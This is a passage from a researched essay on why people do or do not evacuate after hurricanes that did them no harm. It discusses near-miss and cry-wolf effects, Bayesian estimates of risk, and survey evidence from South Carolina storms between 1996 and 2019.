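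The advice follows from Dillon's view of what a near miss changes. One familiar way to make a small risk feel more serious is to add it up over time. If a house has a 3 percent chance of flooding each year, and the years are independent, its chance of flooding at least once in 30 years is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60 percent

The 60 percent figure may surprise someone who thinks of 3 percent as almost nothing. But a homeowner who expects a flood to mean a wet carpet could accept it and still stay at home, because it gives the likelihood of a flood but not how deep the water would be or whether anyone could get out.

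A message could instead describe what almost happened in a particular place. After Irma, officials in Cape Coral could have told residents how high the sea might have risen along their shore without the late wobble in the storm's track. People remember the storm as harmless, but this account presents it as a disaster they narrowly escaped. It also protects the forecasters' reputation by explaining why the warning was justified even though the water did not come.

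Such a message is honest only where the danger was real. If officials described every passing storm as a narrow escape, residents of places that were never at much risk would have good reason to stop believing them, and the cry-wolf effect would replace the near-miss effect. Before writing a message, forecasters can check how real the danger was by looking at the surge they had predicted for the area and how small a change in the track would have brought it ashore.

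### People who tend to feel exposed

Some people may find most near misses alarming, while others dismiss them. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* (2017) introduced the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire that measures this tendency. The researchers wrote 21 items, recruited 298 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and kept the 10 items that worked best.

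To choose them, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models that treats each answer as a clue to a trait nobody can observe directly. "Polytomous" means that an item has more than two possible answers, such as a range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In one common model of this kind, the chance that a person gives answer k or a higher one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

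where θ is the person's tendency to feel vulnerable after a near miss, b is the level of that tendency at which half of people would answer k or higher, and a is how sharply the item separates people. Take an item with a = 2 and with b = 0.5 for the answer "agree". A person of average tendency (θ = 0) has about a 27 percent chance of agreeing or strongly agreeing. A person one unit above average has about a 73 percent chance. If a were close to zero, the two people would answer almost alike, and the item would reveal little about either.

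To check that the scale measured something distinct, the researchers also compared it with questionnaires on risk-taking and on locus of control, which is how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. They concluded that near-miss appraisal was a separate tendency. This agrees with the 2015 finding that willingness to take risks did not explain the near-miss effect.

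Scores on the scale also predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. This is evidence that people's reactions depend on more than what happened in the near miss. But the scale may still be a poor guide to any one person's response. In a sample of 298, a correlation of only 0.12 would be statistically significant, yet it would explain less than 2 percent of the differences in people's responses. The disaster was also hypothetical, as in the earlier hurricane experiments.

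Other studies have identified traits and states of mind with similar effects. *Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) examined prevention focus, a motivation to stay safe and avoid losses. Across three studies, people with a strong prevention focus perceived greater risk in a near-loss. Kirshner changed people's judgments with a simple prompt to think abstractly or concretely. Officials cannot do much about residents' personalities, but they can choose whether to emphasize in a warning that homes stayed dry last year or how often storms of that strength flood the street.

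### Predicting the reaction before people choose

The distinction between resilient and vulnerable near misses would be of little use if researchers could apply it only after seeing what people did. They could then explain either choice by the family with the fallen oak, but could not predict which one the family would make. If the family stayed for the next storm, researchers could say the family saw the house as strong enough to survive anything, and if the family left, that they were thinking about the roof.

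The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance who reads which description. They predicted that people who read about a harmless escape would take fewer precautions than those who read about one with signs of harm. The prediction could have failed, but it held in the 2012 and 2015 experiments. Researchers can also base a prediction on people's answers to the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale instead of on the choice itself, as long as people fill it in before they know what they have to decide.

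However, the experimental evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of interpretation from the effect of information, because a description that includes damage usually also contains more facts. Someone who reads that a tree came down learns that the wind was strong enough to bring down trees, and may take precautions for that reason alone. A more controlled test would tell all participants that the oak fell and missed the house, then ask half of them to list what protected the family and the other half to list what could have gone wrong. Both groups would have the same facts, so any difference in their choices would have to come from how they interpreted them.

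Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, examined what leads people to see a near miss as a sign of resilience or vulnerability, and how that view affects their perception of risk and later preparedness. They found that people who saw a near miss as a sign of resilience underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions, while seeing it as a sign of vulnerability encouraged precautions.

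A real storm is harder to classify as reassuring or alarming than a written scenario in an experiment. A resident might see a fallen tree, a dry living room, a neighbour's torn roof and a news report that the surge was lower than forecast. The theory does not predict how people will weigh these signs. A family may even find the fallen tree reassuring, because their house withstood the storm that brought it down. Visible harm should make alarm more likely on average, but it does not determine how a particular household will react.

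People may also change their minds between storms. Kirshner found that decisions depended partly on how long ago the near miss had happened, so a family frightened in October may feel calm by the following August. Even an accurate interview about their reaction just after the storm could be a poor guide to what they do a year later.

Researchers could test the theory on real evacuations by interviewing residents soon after a near miss and again at the start of the next hurricane season. They would record the damage on each property and on the street, ask people how they saw their escape, and give them the ten-item scale. After the next evacuation order, they would find out who left. They would need to compare households in the same zone with similar houses and similar means of leaving, since a family with a car and relatives inland can act on its fear more easily. If people who had seen a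 tree fall beside their house stayed as often as people with undamaged yards, the theory would have failed to predict real evacuations.

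## When is it reasonable to feel safer after a storm that did no harm?

A family that feels safer after a harmless storm may have learned something or may be making a mistake, depending mainly on how much they knew about the danger beforehand and what the storm tested. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much safer they should feel, and experiments with simulated hurricanes show how people's reactions differ from that.

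### The threshold for leaving

The rule p × L > C weighs the chance of harm and the loss from it against the burden of leaving. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold:

leave when p > C / L

Suppose leaving is as bad as losing $1,000, and being at home during the disaster is as bad as losing $12,000. The family should leave if the chance of harm is above 1 in 12, or about 8.3 percent. At a 10 percent chance, staying has an expected loss of $1,200, so leaving is better by $200. Forecasters recommend the same rule for other kinds of weather. For example, Palmer and Richardson write in *Decisions, decisions…!* that a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent.

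L should include only the losses that leaving would prevent. A flood ruins the carpet whether or not anyone is home, so L is mostly the harm to the people inside. The rule also assumes that the family cares only about average losses. A family willing to accept a higher average loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophe should leave at a lower probability.

A 10 percent chance is close to what coastal residents estimate. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, a repeated survey on the US Gulf Coast, found that people put their own chance of home damage and injury at about 9 percent on average when no storms were active in Florida or Texas, and between about 13 and 16 percent when storms were active there.

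The burden of leaving is harder to estimate, but economists have tried to do so for whole populations. Using mobile phone location data from 12 hurricanes, Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* that evacuation cost between $11 million and more than $120 million per storm, not counting lodging. On average, this was about a tenth of the value economists would place on the lives lost in the storm, though it occasionally exceeded the full value. The comparison does not show whether the evacuations were worthwhile, because that depends on how many more people would have died without them.

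Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, tried to estimate the deaths that evacuation orders prevented. Counties under orders had fewer deaths than similar counties without them, but they also had lower incomes and employment into the second year after the storm. Of the orders issued from 2016 to 2022, 64 percent were justified when Kaplan counted only deaths, but only about a quarter were justified when he included economic losses. These results concern orders for whole counties, and a family in a low-lying house is in far more danger if it stays than the average resident is. Still, they suggest that researchers should not treat every decision to stay as an error.

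### What three harmless storms should change

How far a family should lower its estimate of p after a harmless storm depends on how much evidence the estimate already rests on. Statisticians often describe an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Roughly speaking, a person with this distribution is as sure as someone who started with no opinion and then saw a harmful storms and b harmless ones. The person's best estimate of the chance of harm is

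a / (a + b)

Each new harmless storm adds 1 to b, and each harmful one adds 1 to a.

Suppose a newcomer to the coast has a vague idea that a storm like the one approaching has a 10 percent chance of doing harm. A Beta(1, 9) distribution could represent this belief, giving it the weight of only ten observed storms. After three harmless storms of the same kind, the newcomer's estimate falls to 1/13, or 7.7 percent, which is below the 8.3 percent threshold for leaving. The expected loss from staying is now about $920, less than the $1,000 burden of leaving, so the newcomer should stay.

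A neighbour who has studied the local records also puts the chance at 10 percent, but with a Beta(10, 90) prior, which carries as much weight as 100 observed storms. After the same three storms, the neighbour's estimate falls only to 10/103, or 9.7 percent, so the neighbour should still leave. The estimate would drop below the threshold only after 21 harmless storms in a row.

The neighbour barely changes the estimate because three harmless storms are weak evidence. Three storms in a row would do no harm about 86 percent of the time if the true chance of harm were 5 percent per storm, and about 51 percent of the time if it were 20 percent. Someone who began with a vague estimate should still take this weak evidence seriously, since they have little else to go on.

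The newcomer and the neighbour started with the same estimate and saw the same storms, but only the newcomer has a good reason to stop evacuating. A researcher who saw both stay for the fourth storm would need to know how sure each had been of that estimate to tell which one had made a mistake.

The newcomer's change of mind also depends on starting close to the threshold. If staying could be as bad as losing $100,000, the threshold is 1 percent, and even the newcomer would need more than 90 harmless storms to justify staying, which is more than anyone will see in a lifetime. This is usually the situation for people in the most dangerous surge zones, who can reasonably feel a little safer after a harmless storm but should still evacuate.

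*Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) gives a real example of this kind of update. It estimates the chance that a spacecraft explodes as it re-enters the atmosphere. All five of Europe's ATV cargo craft had re-entered without exploding, and including this evidence lowered the best estimate to 10 percent, but the plausible range still ran from 2 to 25 percent. The researchers became less certain of the figure because the five safe re-entries partly contradicted what experts had told them to expect.

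The calculation also rules out two common mistakes that Sandman calls gambler's fallacies. Some people, including many safety professionals, think a series of near misses means an accident is overdue. Others think it means near misses will continue. If the hazard is not changing, an accident never becomes overdue, and the estimated chance of one falls only as much as the evidence justifies.

### Storms that turn away and storms that strike

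A storm can do no harm to a house because it went somewhere else or because the house withstood it. So far, the example has treated both cases as the same kind of evidence. To separate them, we can split p into the chance that the storm strikes and the chance that it does harm if it strikes.

Suppose a storm has a one-in-three chance of striking a house and, if it strikes, a 30 percent chance of doing harm. The overall chance of harm is then 10 percent. If the 30 percent is a rough estimate with the weight of ten earlier strikes, we can represent it as a Beta(3, 7) distribution. Three harmless strikes would lower the estimate to 3/13, or 23 percent, and the overall chance of harm to 7.7 percent. If the three storms had turned away instead, they would have given no evidence about how well the house withstands a strike, so both the 30 percent and the overall 10 percent would stay the same.

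Forecasters' published errors, which cover hundreds of forecasts, are a much better guide to the chance of a strike than three storms that turned away from one address. Those three misses are only weak evidence that the chance is less than one in three. They also give a resident who still trusts the forecast no reason to think the house is safe, because none of the storms hit it.

Even a harmless strike shows only how well the house withstands that kind of storm. Wind pressure on a wall rises with the square of the wind's speed, so a 150-mile-an-hour wind pushes about four times as hard as a 75-mile-an-hour one. Damage can rise even faster. According to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, Hurricane Charley, with winds of about 150 miles an hour, destroyed around 20 percent of urban trees, while Hurricane Andrew, with winds of about 165, destroyed nearly 40 percent.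 Rain, the length of the storm and the kind of tree matter too, so wind does not explain the whole difference. Still, if the trees in a yard survive a Category 1 hurricane, that is poor evidence that they would survive a Category 4.

Feeling safer is much more reasonable when the earlier storm was stronger than the one approaching. A house that came through a Category 4 hurricane undamaged will probably withstand the wind of a Category 1, unless the earlier storm weakened it. But if no surge reached the house, the earlier storm did not test it against flooding, however strong the wind was.

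### When close calls are a sign of danger

Engineers often treat near misses as warnings. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, accidents are too rare to teach much about their causes, so safety analysts also study accident precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how a US reporting system for pilots received accounts of skilled crews who almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even while following at the prescribed distance. The reports did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and nobody corrected the problem until several aircraft had crashed.

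Nuclear engineers can measure how close a near miss came to an accident. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) explains that they start with a model of everything that could lead to reactor core damage. Suppose a small pipe break releases coolant while an emergency generator is out of order. The analysts set the probability of the leak to 1 and the probabilities of other initial accidents to 0, and mark the generator as failed. They then calculate the chance that core damage would follow. According to *The fair reward problem* (2019), a higher chance means a nearer miss, and the nuclear industry has had hundreds of significant precursors but few accidents.

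These results can help estimate how often accidents will happen. A simple method is to add up the chances of disaster in each near miss and divide by the number of years. If a town had three near misses in 30 years, with a 5, 10 and 20 percent chance of disaster, the sum is 0.35 and the estimate is about 1.2 percent a year, whereas counting only actual disasters would give zero. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several methods of this kind using simulated data and wrote that near misses can help produce accurate estimates when accident data are scarce.

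This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which harmless storms made the danger look smaller. Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, shows how both can be right. Near misses are evidence that dangerous events are common but also that each one is less likely to end in catastrophe. Starting from even odds on both questions, if a place has had N near-miss years and no catastrophe in T years, the estimates are

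chance that a year is dangerous = (1 + N) / (2 + T)

chance that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe = 1 / (2 + N)

Two hypothetical towns have each gone 20 years without a catastrophe, one with two near-miss years and the other with eight. In the first town, the next year has a 13.6 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous year has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.4 percent. In the second, those chances are 40.9 and 10 percent, so the overall chance is 4.1 percent. The second town is slightly more likely to have a catastrophe next year, even though a dangerous year there is less likely to end in one.

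A resident deciding whether to evacuate already knows that a storm is coming, so they need to estimate the chance of harm from this storm. Near misses can reasonably lower that estimate. Someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance or a house needs to estimate the chance of harm over the whole year, and the same near misses can raise that estimate. A run of close calls could therefore be a reason both to buy more insurance and to worry slightly less about each storm.

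Grilo also points out that a long run of escapes suggests they were not very narrow. If every dangerous year had a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a town would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 of them. With a 5 percent chance, it would survive all 20 more than a third of the time. But counting escapes is most useful when people have no better way to judge how close each one was. A surge model showing that a small change in the storm's track would have flooded the town is much better evidence of how close that escape was than the fact that the town stayed dry.

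### Learning from simulated storms

In a computer game, researchers can work out the best choice for each storm and compare it with what people do. In *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012), 203 students and staff at a university in the northeastern US played a hurricane game. Each player owned a home worth $50,000 in game money and saw 10 to 14 storms in each of three simulated years. For each storm, players could board up the home for $100 to $500, which protected up to half its value, or choose "evacuate" for $2,500, which protected all of it. Everyone received $10 in real money, and three randomly chosen players could win up to $50 more, depending on how well they did.

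Full protection was worthwhile if a storm threatened to destroy at least 5 percent of the home's value. The instructions said that any hurricane that came close would do so. But when full protection was the best choice, players bought it only 33 percent of the time in the first year and 50 percent in the third. When no protection was needed, they bought it only 14 percent of the time in the first year and 10 percent in the third. Their total costs for damage and protection were 274 percent higher than necessary in the first year and 186 percent higher in the third.

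The more damage players had suffered in the last storm, the more protection they bought for the next, even after Meyer accounted for the new storm's strength and distance, the players' worry and their usual spending. Damage that their precautions had prevented made no detectable difference, although a screen after each storm showed them what they would have lost without protection. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because a loss that precautions prevented is just as good evidence of danger as one that happened.

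Meyer also found that after a Category 4 storm passed too far away to do much damage, players bought slightly less protection for the next one. This near-miss effect seemed to be limited to the strongest storms. Since players could see the strength and path of each new storm, the previous miss gave them almost no reason to spend less.

Meyer suggests that people may learn by trial and error, and illustrates this with a simple game about buying storm shutters each year. If P is the chance that someone buys them this year, the chance next year is

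αP + (1 − α)x

where α is how much people stick to their habits, and x is how strongly the past year encouraged them to buy. If a storm came, x is 1. If none came, x depends on how vividly they imagine the damage one could have done. Meyer's example uses α = 0.6 and x = 0.2 for a quiet year. Someone with a 50 percent chance of buying shutters would have a 70 percent chance after a storm, but only about 26 percent after three quiet years. In this example, storms come in one year out of five and are costly enough that people should buy shutters every year. On average, they would buy them only 36 percent of the time.

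The beta calculation can be written in almost the same form, as a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest outcome, but it gives the latest outcome much less weight. The next storm counts for about 9 percent of the new estimate for the newcomer with Beta(1, 9), and about 1 percent for the well-informed neighbour. These weights shrink as experience accumulates, whereas in Meyer's example the past year always counts for 40 percent, regardless of how many years came before. The comparison is loose, because Meyer's rule describes what people buy rather than what they believe. But it shows how someone could keep reacting strongly to each new storm and never settle on a good policy.

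This pattern is harder to recognise outside the laboratory. Meyer notes that sales of new US flood insurance policies rose by 53 percent in the year after Hurricane Katrina but returned to their earlier level by 2008. People may have forgotten the danger, or they may have bought too much insurance out of fear and then corrected the mistake.

In a second experiment, 130 people could buy improvements that stayed with the house and seasonal ones that they had to buy again each year. By their third house, they had reached more than 80 percent of full protection, although they should have bought all of it at once. They tended not to replace the seasonal improvements until more storms came. Evacuation is like the seasonal improvements because people have to choose it again for every storm.

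Although the game had a button labeled as evacuation, it is weaker evidence about real evacuation decisions. Evacuating saved the house in the game, whereas a real evacuation protects people but not their house. Also, only 8 percent of players in the first experiment had ever been in a hurricane.

*Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes a version of the Stormview simulation in which 356 Floridians followed an imaginary Hurricane Gabrielle from a virtual living room. About 90 percent of them had been through a hurricane. During the simulation, they could watch television, listen to the radio, check websites or hear from neighbours. At four points, they reported how worried they were and what they would do. By the third, Gabrielle was a Category 4 storm close to the Bahamas.

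People who had never been through a hurricane were the most worried and the quickest to prepare. Those who had been through one were less worried whether or not it had damaged their property, though the difference was about twice as large for people who had suffered no damage. At the same level of worry, people who had suffered damage were still less likely to say they would evacuate than people who had never been through a hurricane.

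Some of this lower concern could be reasonable, since people whose houses had withstood a hurricane had learned something about their houses. But Meyer and colleagues note that the storms of 2004 and 2005 were mostly not very intense in the parts of Florida they studied, and that many residents had probably experienced only the edges of them. Those storms were poor evidence of what a Category 4 hurricane would do. The lower concern among people who had suffered damage is harder to justify, because a harmful storm should raise their estimate of the chance of harm. They could still have learned that the damage was easier to bear than they had feared, which would lower L.

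The researchers could not control who had been through a hurricane, and only about 36 participants had not. These may have been mostly newcomers, who could differ from other residents in many ways. The researchers did control what participants read about earlier storms that season. Some read about a quiet season and others about several destructive hurricanes, two of them in Florida, but this had no detectable effect on their concern or preparations. In this case, people responded roughly as they should according to the calculation, because earlier storms elsewhere are of little use in predicting where Gabrielle will go or whether a particular house will withstand it.

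### When the underestimate is illegitimate

Tinsley and colleagues write that people "illegitimately underestimate" danger after a resilient near miss. This criticism is most convincing when people already have good information about the odds. In the 2011 evacuation experiment, the researchers told participants the chance of damage, so the earlier near miss gave them no good reason to revise their estimate of it. Expecting milder damage would have been reasonable only if the earlier storm had struck and was about as strong as the new one.

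The criticism is less convincing when people have to work out the odds for themselves. Someone with only a vague idea of the danger should lower their estimate of it after harmless storms, and if leaving was barely worthwhile before, a small drop can justify staying. To show that such a person has made a mistake, researchers would need to ask how likely the person thought harm was before the storm, how sure they were, and how likely they thought it was afterwards. A drop from 10 to 8 percent after three harmless strikes might be reasonable, but a drop to 2 percent would be very hard to defend.

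## Did repeated misses in South Carolina reduce evacuation?

In the summer of 1996, two hurricanes threatened South Carolina eight weeks apart, and both struck North Carolina instead. South Carolina's governor ordered nearly the same coastal evacuation each time. People who left for Hurricane Bertha in July had, in hindsight, evacuated unnecessarily, and in September they had to decide whether to leave again for Hurricane Fran. More people left for Fran than for Bertha, which suggests that an unnecessary evacuation did not make people much less willing to leave the next time.

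### Bertha and Fran

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, used the two storms to look for a cry-wolf effect. Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 in Myrtle Beach, in the north. They approached people at the entrances of grocery and discount stores, and about three-quarters agreed to talk. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran.

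About 76 percent had made the same choice both times. Combining the three figures implies that about 21 percent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3 percent left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. Any strong cry-wolf effect should have shown up in that 3 percent, who had evacuated unnecessarily the first time. The 21 and 3 percent figures are approximate because some of the people interviewed had been in the area for only one of the storms.

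Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. Nearly half said it would depend, about a third said yes and 21 percent said no. A few of those who said no complained that officials had "cried wolf too often" or that recent storms had missed. Far more of them thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Others had to work, and a few feared they would not be able to get back afterwards. Dow concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role.

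These answers are stronger evidence against the idea that people had come to distrust warnings than against the near-miss effect. Someone who had come to see hurricanes as milder after two harmless ones would probably say "my house is safe" rather than "the last two storms missed". An interviewer would then record a belief about the house, even though the misses had caused it.

Dow was more worried about what looked like a growing group of people who would not leave no matter what. In the talk, Dow put this group at almost a third of residents, although only 21 percent had answered no. Of those who said no, 81 percent had stayed for both storms. Without interviews from before Bertha, we can't tell whether the misses made them less willing to leave or whether they had never intended to leave for any hurricane.

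### The same two storms in North Carolina

A higher evacuation rate for Fran does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran was more dangerous than Bertha, being stronger and larger throughout its approach. If 70 percent of residents would have left for Fran had Bertha never happened, then the wasted trip for Bertha kept 10 percent of residents at home, even though the rate rose from 42 percent for Bertha to 60 percent for Fran.

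A government survey of the same storms helps with this problem. Baker (1997) interviewed 412 people in and around Myrtle Beach and 403 in southeastern North Carolina by telephone for the US Army Corps of Engineers, and reported the results in *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina*. In the South Carolina sample, 34 percent had left for Bertha and 49 percent for Fran. Of those who left for Bertha, 89 percent also left for Fran, compared with 29 percent of those who had stayed. These figures imply that about 77 percent made the same choice both times, almost exactly the share Dow and Cutter found outside the shops.

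The North Carolina interviews provide a comparison group. Bertha came ashore there with winds of 105 miles an hour, so people who had left the coast had much less reason to think that the warning was false. If the miss had discouraged people in South Carolina, they should have been less likely to leave a second time than people in North Carolina. The results were nearly identical:

| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
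|---|---|---|
| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

Fran's greater strength cannot easily explain this, because people in both states faced the stronger storm. However, only about 126 people in the South Carolina sample and 160 in the North Carolina sample had left for Bertha. With groups that small, chance could shift the 2-point gap between 89 and 91 percent by about 7 points in either direction. The miss could therefore have reduced repeat evacuation by as much as 9 points, but a reduction of 20 or 30 points is very unlikely.

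The comparison has other weaknesses. Many evacuees in North Carolina probably also came home to an undamaged house, which would make the two groups more alike than the storm tracks suggest. People in South Carolina heard a firmer message the second time. Around Myrtle Beach, the order for Fran covered a smaller area than the one for Bertha, but the share of people who understood that they had to leave rose from 29 to 44 percent, compared with a rise from 28 to 37 percent in North Carolina. Since people who thought they had to leave were much more likely to go, the larger rise may have hidden some reluctance in South Carolina.

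Baker also interviewed people who had stayed home during Bertha. Those in South Carolina had waited for a storm that turned away, while many in North Carolina had been through a real, if moderate, hurricane. The near-miss effect could have made either group less likely to leave for Fran. They evacuated at almost equal rates, which shows that the two experiences had similar effects, or none. We can't tell from this how many would have left if Bertha had never come.

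### Trust in officials

In Dow and Cutter's interviews, 15 to 18 percent of people named the Weather Channel, a cable station, as the most reliable source of information, while only 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office. Dow took this as a sign that officials had lost credibility.

People who trust the governor can still consider a weather channel a better source on the weather. Baker asked more directly whether the information people had received from officials was accurate. In South Carolina, 89 percent of those who had received information about Fran from local government said it was, and 82 percent said the same of information from state government. Evacuees there most often said they left because of advice or orders from elected officials (48 percent).

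In North Carolina the accuracy ratings were somewhat higher, at 95 and 92 percent. Baker suggests that this may be partly because Fran struck North Carolina and missed South Carolina. The misses may therefore have slightly reduced trust in officials without keeping many people at home. Fewer than 10 percent of those who stayed during Fran gave having "left unnecessarily in past storms" as a reason.

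### Six storms in Horry County

Two storms can show only how people respond to one miss. Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, had several more. After Hurricane Bonnie in 1998, Dow and Cutter's team interviewed residents there about Bonnie and the two storms of 1996, and 223 agreed to take part in later research. In 1999 the researchers wrote to them again, and 123 replied. The results, from Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, cover six storms:

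| Storm | Date | Highest wind (mph) | Strength at landfall | Panel members who evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha | July 1996 | 115 | Category 2 | 38% |
| Fran | September 1996 | 121 | Category 3 | 46% |
| Bonnie | August 1998 | 115 | Category 2 to 3 | 44% |
| Dennis | August–September 1999 | 104 | Tropical storm | 17% |
| Floyd | September 1999 | 155 | Category 2 | 84% |
| Irene | October 1999 | 109 | Tropical storm | 7% |

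Evacuation rates mostly follow the storms' highest winds, with a correlation of about 0.93 across the six storms, or 0.84 without Floyd. They do not fall steadily as the misses accumulate. Landfall strength is a worse guide because Floyd had weakened to Category 2 by landfall, and people had to decide days earlier, when it was far stronger.

Bertha and Bonnie are the most useful storms to compare, because both had winds that reached 115 miles an hour. The panel had been through two misses by the time Bonnie came, yet slightly more of them left than for Bertha, 44 percent compared with 38 percent. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, although the difference is only about seven people. Bonnie may have looked more dangerous when people were deciding, because Bertha's winds had dropped to about 80 miles an hour for most of its approach to the Carolinas.

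However, only 7 percent left for Irene, compared with 17 percent for Dennis, even though Irene's highest winds were slightly stronger. Irene arrived about a month after the enormous traffic jams of the Floyd evacuation, and people may not have wanted to go through that again. But the two storms took different paths, and officials may not have given the same advice for both, so the drop is weak evidence that repeated misses reduced evacuation.

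Most of the panel evacuated for Floyd, a very powerful storm, even after four misses in just over three years. This is weaker evidence about ordinary hurricanes, because a storm with winds of 155 miles an hour gives most coastal families such strong reason to leave that a modest cry-wolf or near-miss effect would not keep them at home.

The panel was also unusually likely to evacuate. Dow and Cutter surveyed randomly chosen households by telephone at the same time, and found that 62 percent of Horry County residents had evacuated for Floyd, about 20 points fewer than in the panel. They thought that people especially concerned about hurricanes may have been more willing to reply. In the panel, 89 percent reported an earlier evacuation, compared with 44 percent in the telephone survey, which covered the state's whole coast.

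Even a panel of people inclined to evacuate could show a decline if they grew tired of leaving. But residents who were already fed up may have refused to join or not returned the second questionnaire, and the panel would have lost the people most likely to show a cry-wolf effect. The evacuation rates for Bertha and Fran also rely on what people remembered two years later, though they are close to the 34 and 49 percent that Baker found within months.

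### Reasons for staying and leaving

The clearest contrary evidence from the panel is that past experience was the second most common main reason for staying during Floyd, after the belief that home was safe. However, only 15 people answered the question, and four of them (26.7 percent) gave this reason. Of the 76 panel members who gave a main reason for leaving, four (5.3 percent) also named past experience.

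The larger telephone survey is ambiguous in the same way. Past experience was the main reason for 7 percent of those who stayed and 17 percent of those who left. It mattered more in the south of the state, and Dow and Cutter thought this might reflect memories of Hurricane Hugo, a Category 4 storm that struck South Carolina in 1989.

When people said they would never leave, that was also a poor guide to what they later did. Dow (2000), in *Learning from the Hurricane Floyd Evacuation in South Carolina*, compared what panel members had said after Bonnie with what they did a year later. Of those who had said they would evacuate in future, 97 percent left for Floyd, but so did 70 percent of those who had said they would not. Twelve of the latter group explained what had changed their minds, and more than half mentioned the storm's strength and the likelihood of a nearby landfall. The fifth of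 residents who ruled out leaving after Fran may therefore have been thinking of another storm like Bertha or Fran, rather than one like Floyd.

Most residents did not treat Floyd as a false alarm either, although it also came ashore in North Carolina. In both surveys, more than 80 percent said that evacuating had been right, given what people knew beforehand. About 27 percent of the panel thought the governor had overestimated the risks of hurricanes, but the same share thought the Weather Channel had too.

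### Evacuation fatigue

Repeated evacuations could make people reluctant to go through the expense and trouble again, even if they trust the forecasts and fear hurricanes as much as ever. This reluctance is often called evacuation fatigue. In the rule p × L > C, it raises C rather than lowering p or L.

The Floyd evacuation gave South Carolinians good reason to expect that leaving would be hard. About half a million people in the state evacuated, and driving 100 miles on the interstates sometimes took more than 15 hours. In the telephone survey, 11 percent of those who stayed mentioned traffic. Dow noted that in four years of research, traffic had never before been among the top three reasons for staying. People worried about traffic may need a better road plan more than a stronger warning. By June 2000, the state had a plan to turn all lanes of Interstate 26 away from the coast.

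Traffic was still a concern a decade later. For the *2011 South Carolina Hurricane Evacuation Behavioral Study*, Cutter, Emrich and colleagues (2011) analysed 3,272 postal questionnaires from the state's eight coastal counties. In answer to an open-ended question about what would discourage them from leaving, people most often named the strength of the storm (24 percent), traffic (10 percent) and the storm's path (8 percent). Earlier false alarms were not among the main reasons.

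About 77 percent of respondents said they would probably leave for a major hurricane, but only 21 percent said so for a Category 1 or 2. The figure for the weaker storms rose to 75 percent under a mandatory order, which suggests that residents had not stopped listening to officials. However, these were stated intentions, and 61 percent of respondents were over 60, compared with about a quarter of the coastal population.

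Real evacuations then became frequent again. In *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls*, published in The Conversation just after Hurricane Florence in 2018, Cutter gave an early estimate that 70 to 75 percent of coastal South Carolinians had left, up from 64 percent for Hurricane Matthew in 2016. Cutter partly credited Florence's strength and people's recent experience. If the estimate is roughly right, fatigue had not yet reduced evacuation across the coast as a whole.

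But in September 2019, Hurricane Dorian became the fourth storm in four years that some people in the Southeast had been told to flee, according to Claims Journal's *Southeast Officials Worry About Storm Evacuation Fatigue* (2019). The mayor of Hilton Head kept meeting residents who said they were tired of leaving and wanted to stay this time. In Horry County, the emergency coordinator estimated that only 15 to 40 percent of people in the evacuation zones had left, depending on the area, according to SCETV, the state's public broadcaster. The chairman of the county council blamed complacency.

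Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but not the only one, for the fall in evacuation from about 70 percent for Florence to 40 percent or less for Dorian within a year. The Florence estimate covered the whole coast, the Dorian estimate covered a single county, and neither came from a finished survey. Forecasters also expected Dorian to stay offshore. Horry County's evacuation rates had varied more than that within a few weeks in 1999, when 84 percent of the panel left for Floyd and 7 percent for Irene. In the 2011 study, 12 percent of people in Horry and neighbouring Georgetown County said they would probably leave for a Category 1 or 2 hurricane, but 68 percent said they would if officials ordered it.

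So if residents saw Dorian as a weak storm, fewer of them left under the evacuation order than had predicted they would. Fatigue may explain some of the gap, but so may the ordinary obstacles that keep people from doing what they intend. The sociologist Jeannie Haubert told SCETV that two or three days away can cost a family $1,000 in lost wages, meals and hotel rooms, and that poorer families can't afford two or three evacuations in a season or two. A family that spent its savings on evacuating for Florence may stay home for Dorian without having become complacent. To measure fatigue properly, researchers would have to follow the same households from one storm to the next, as a later study of Floridians did for Dorian.

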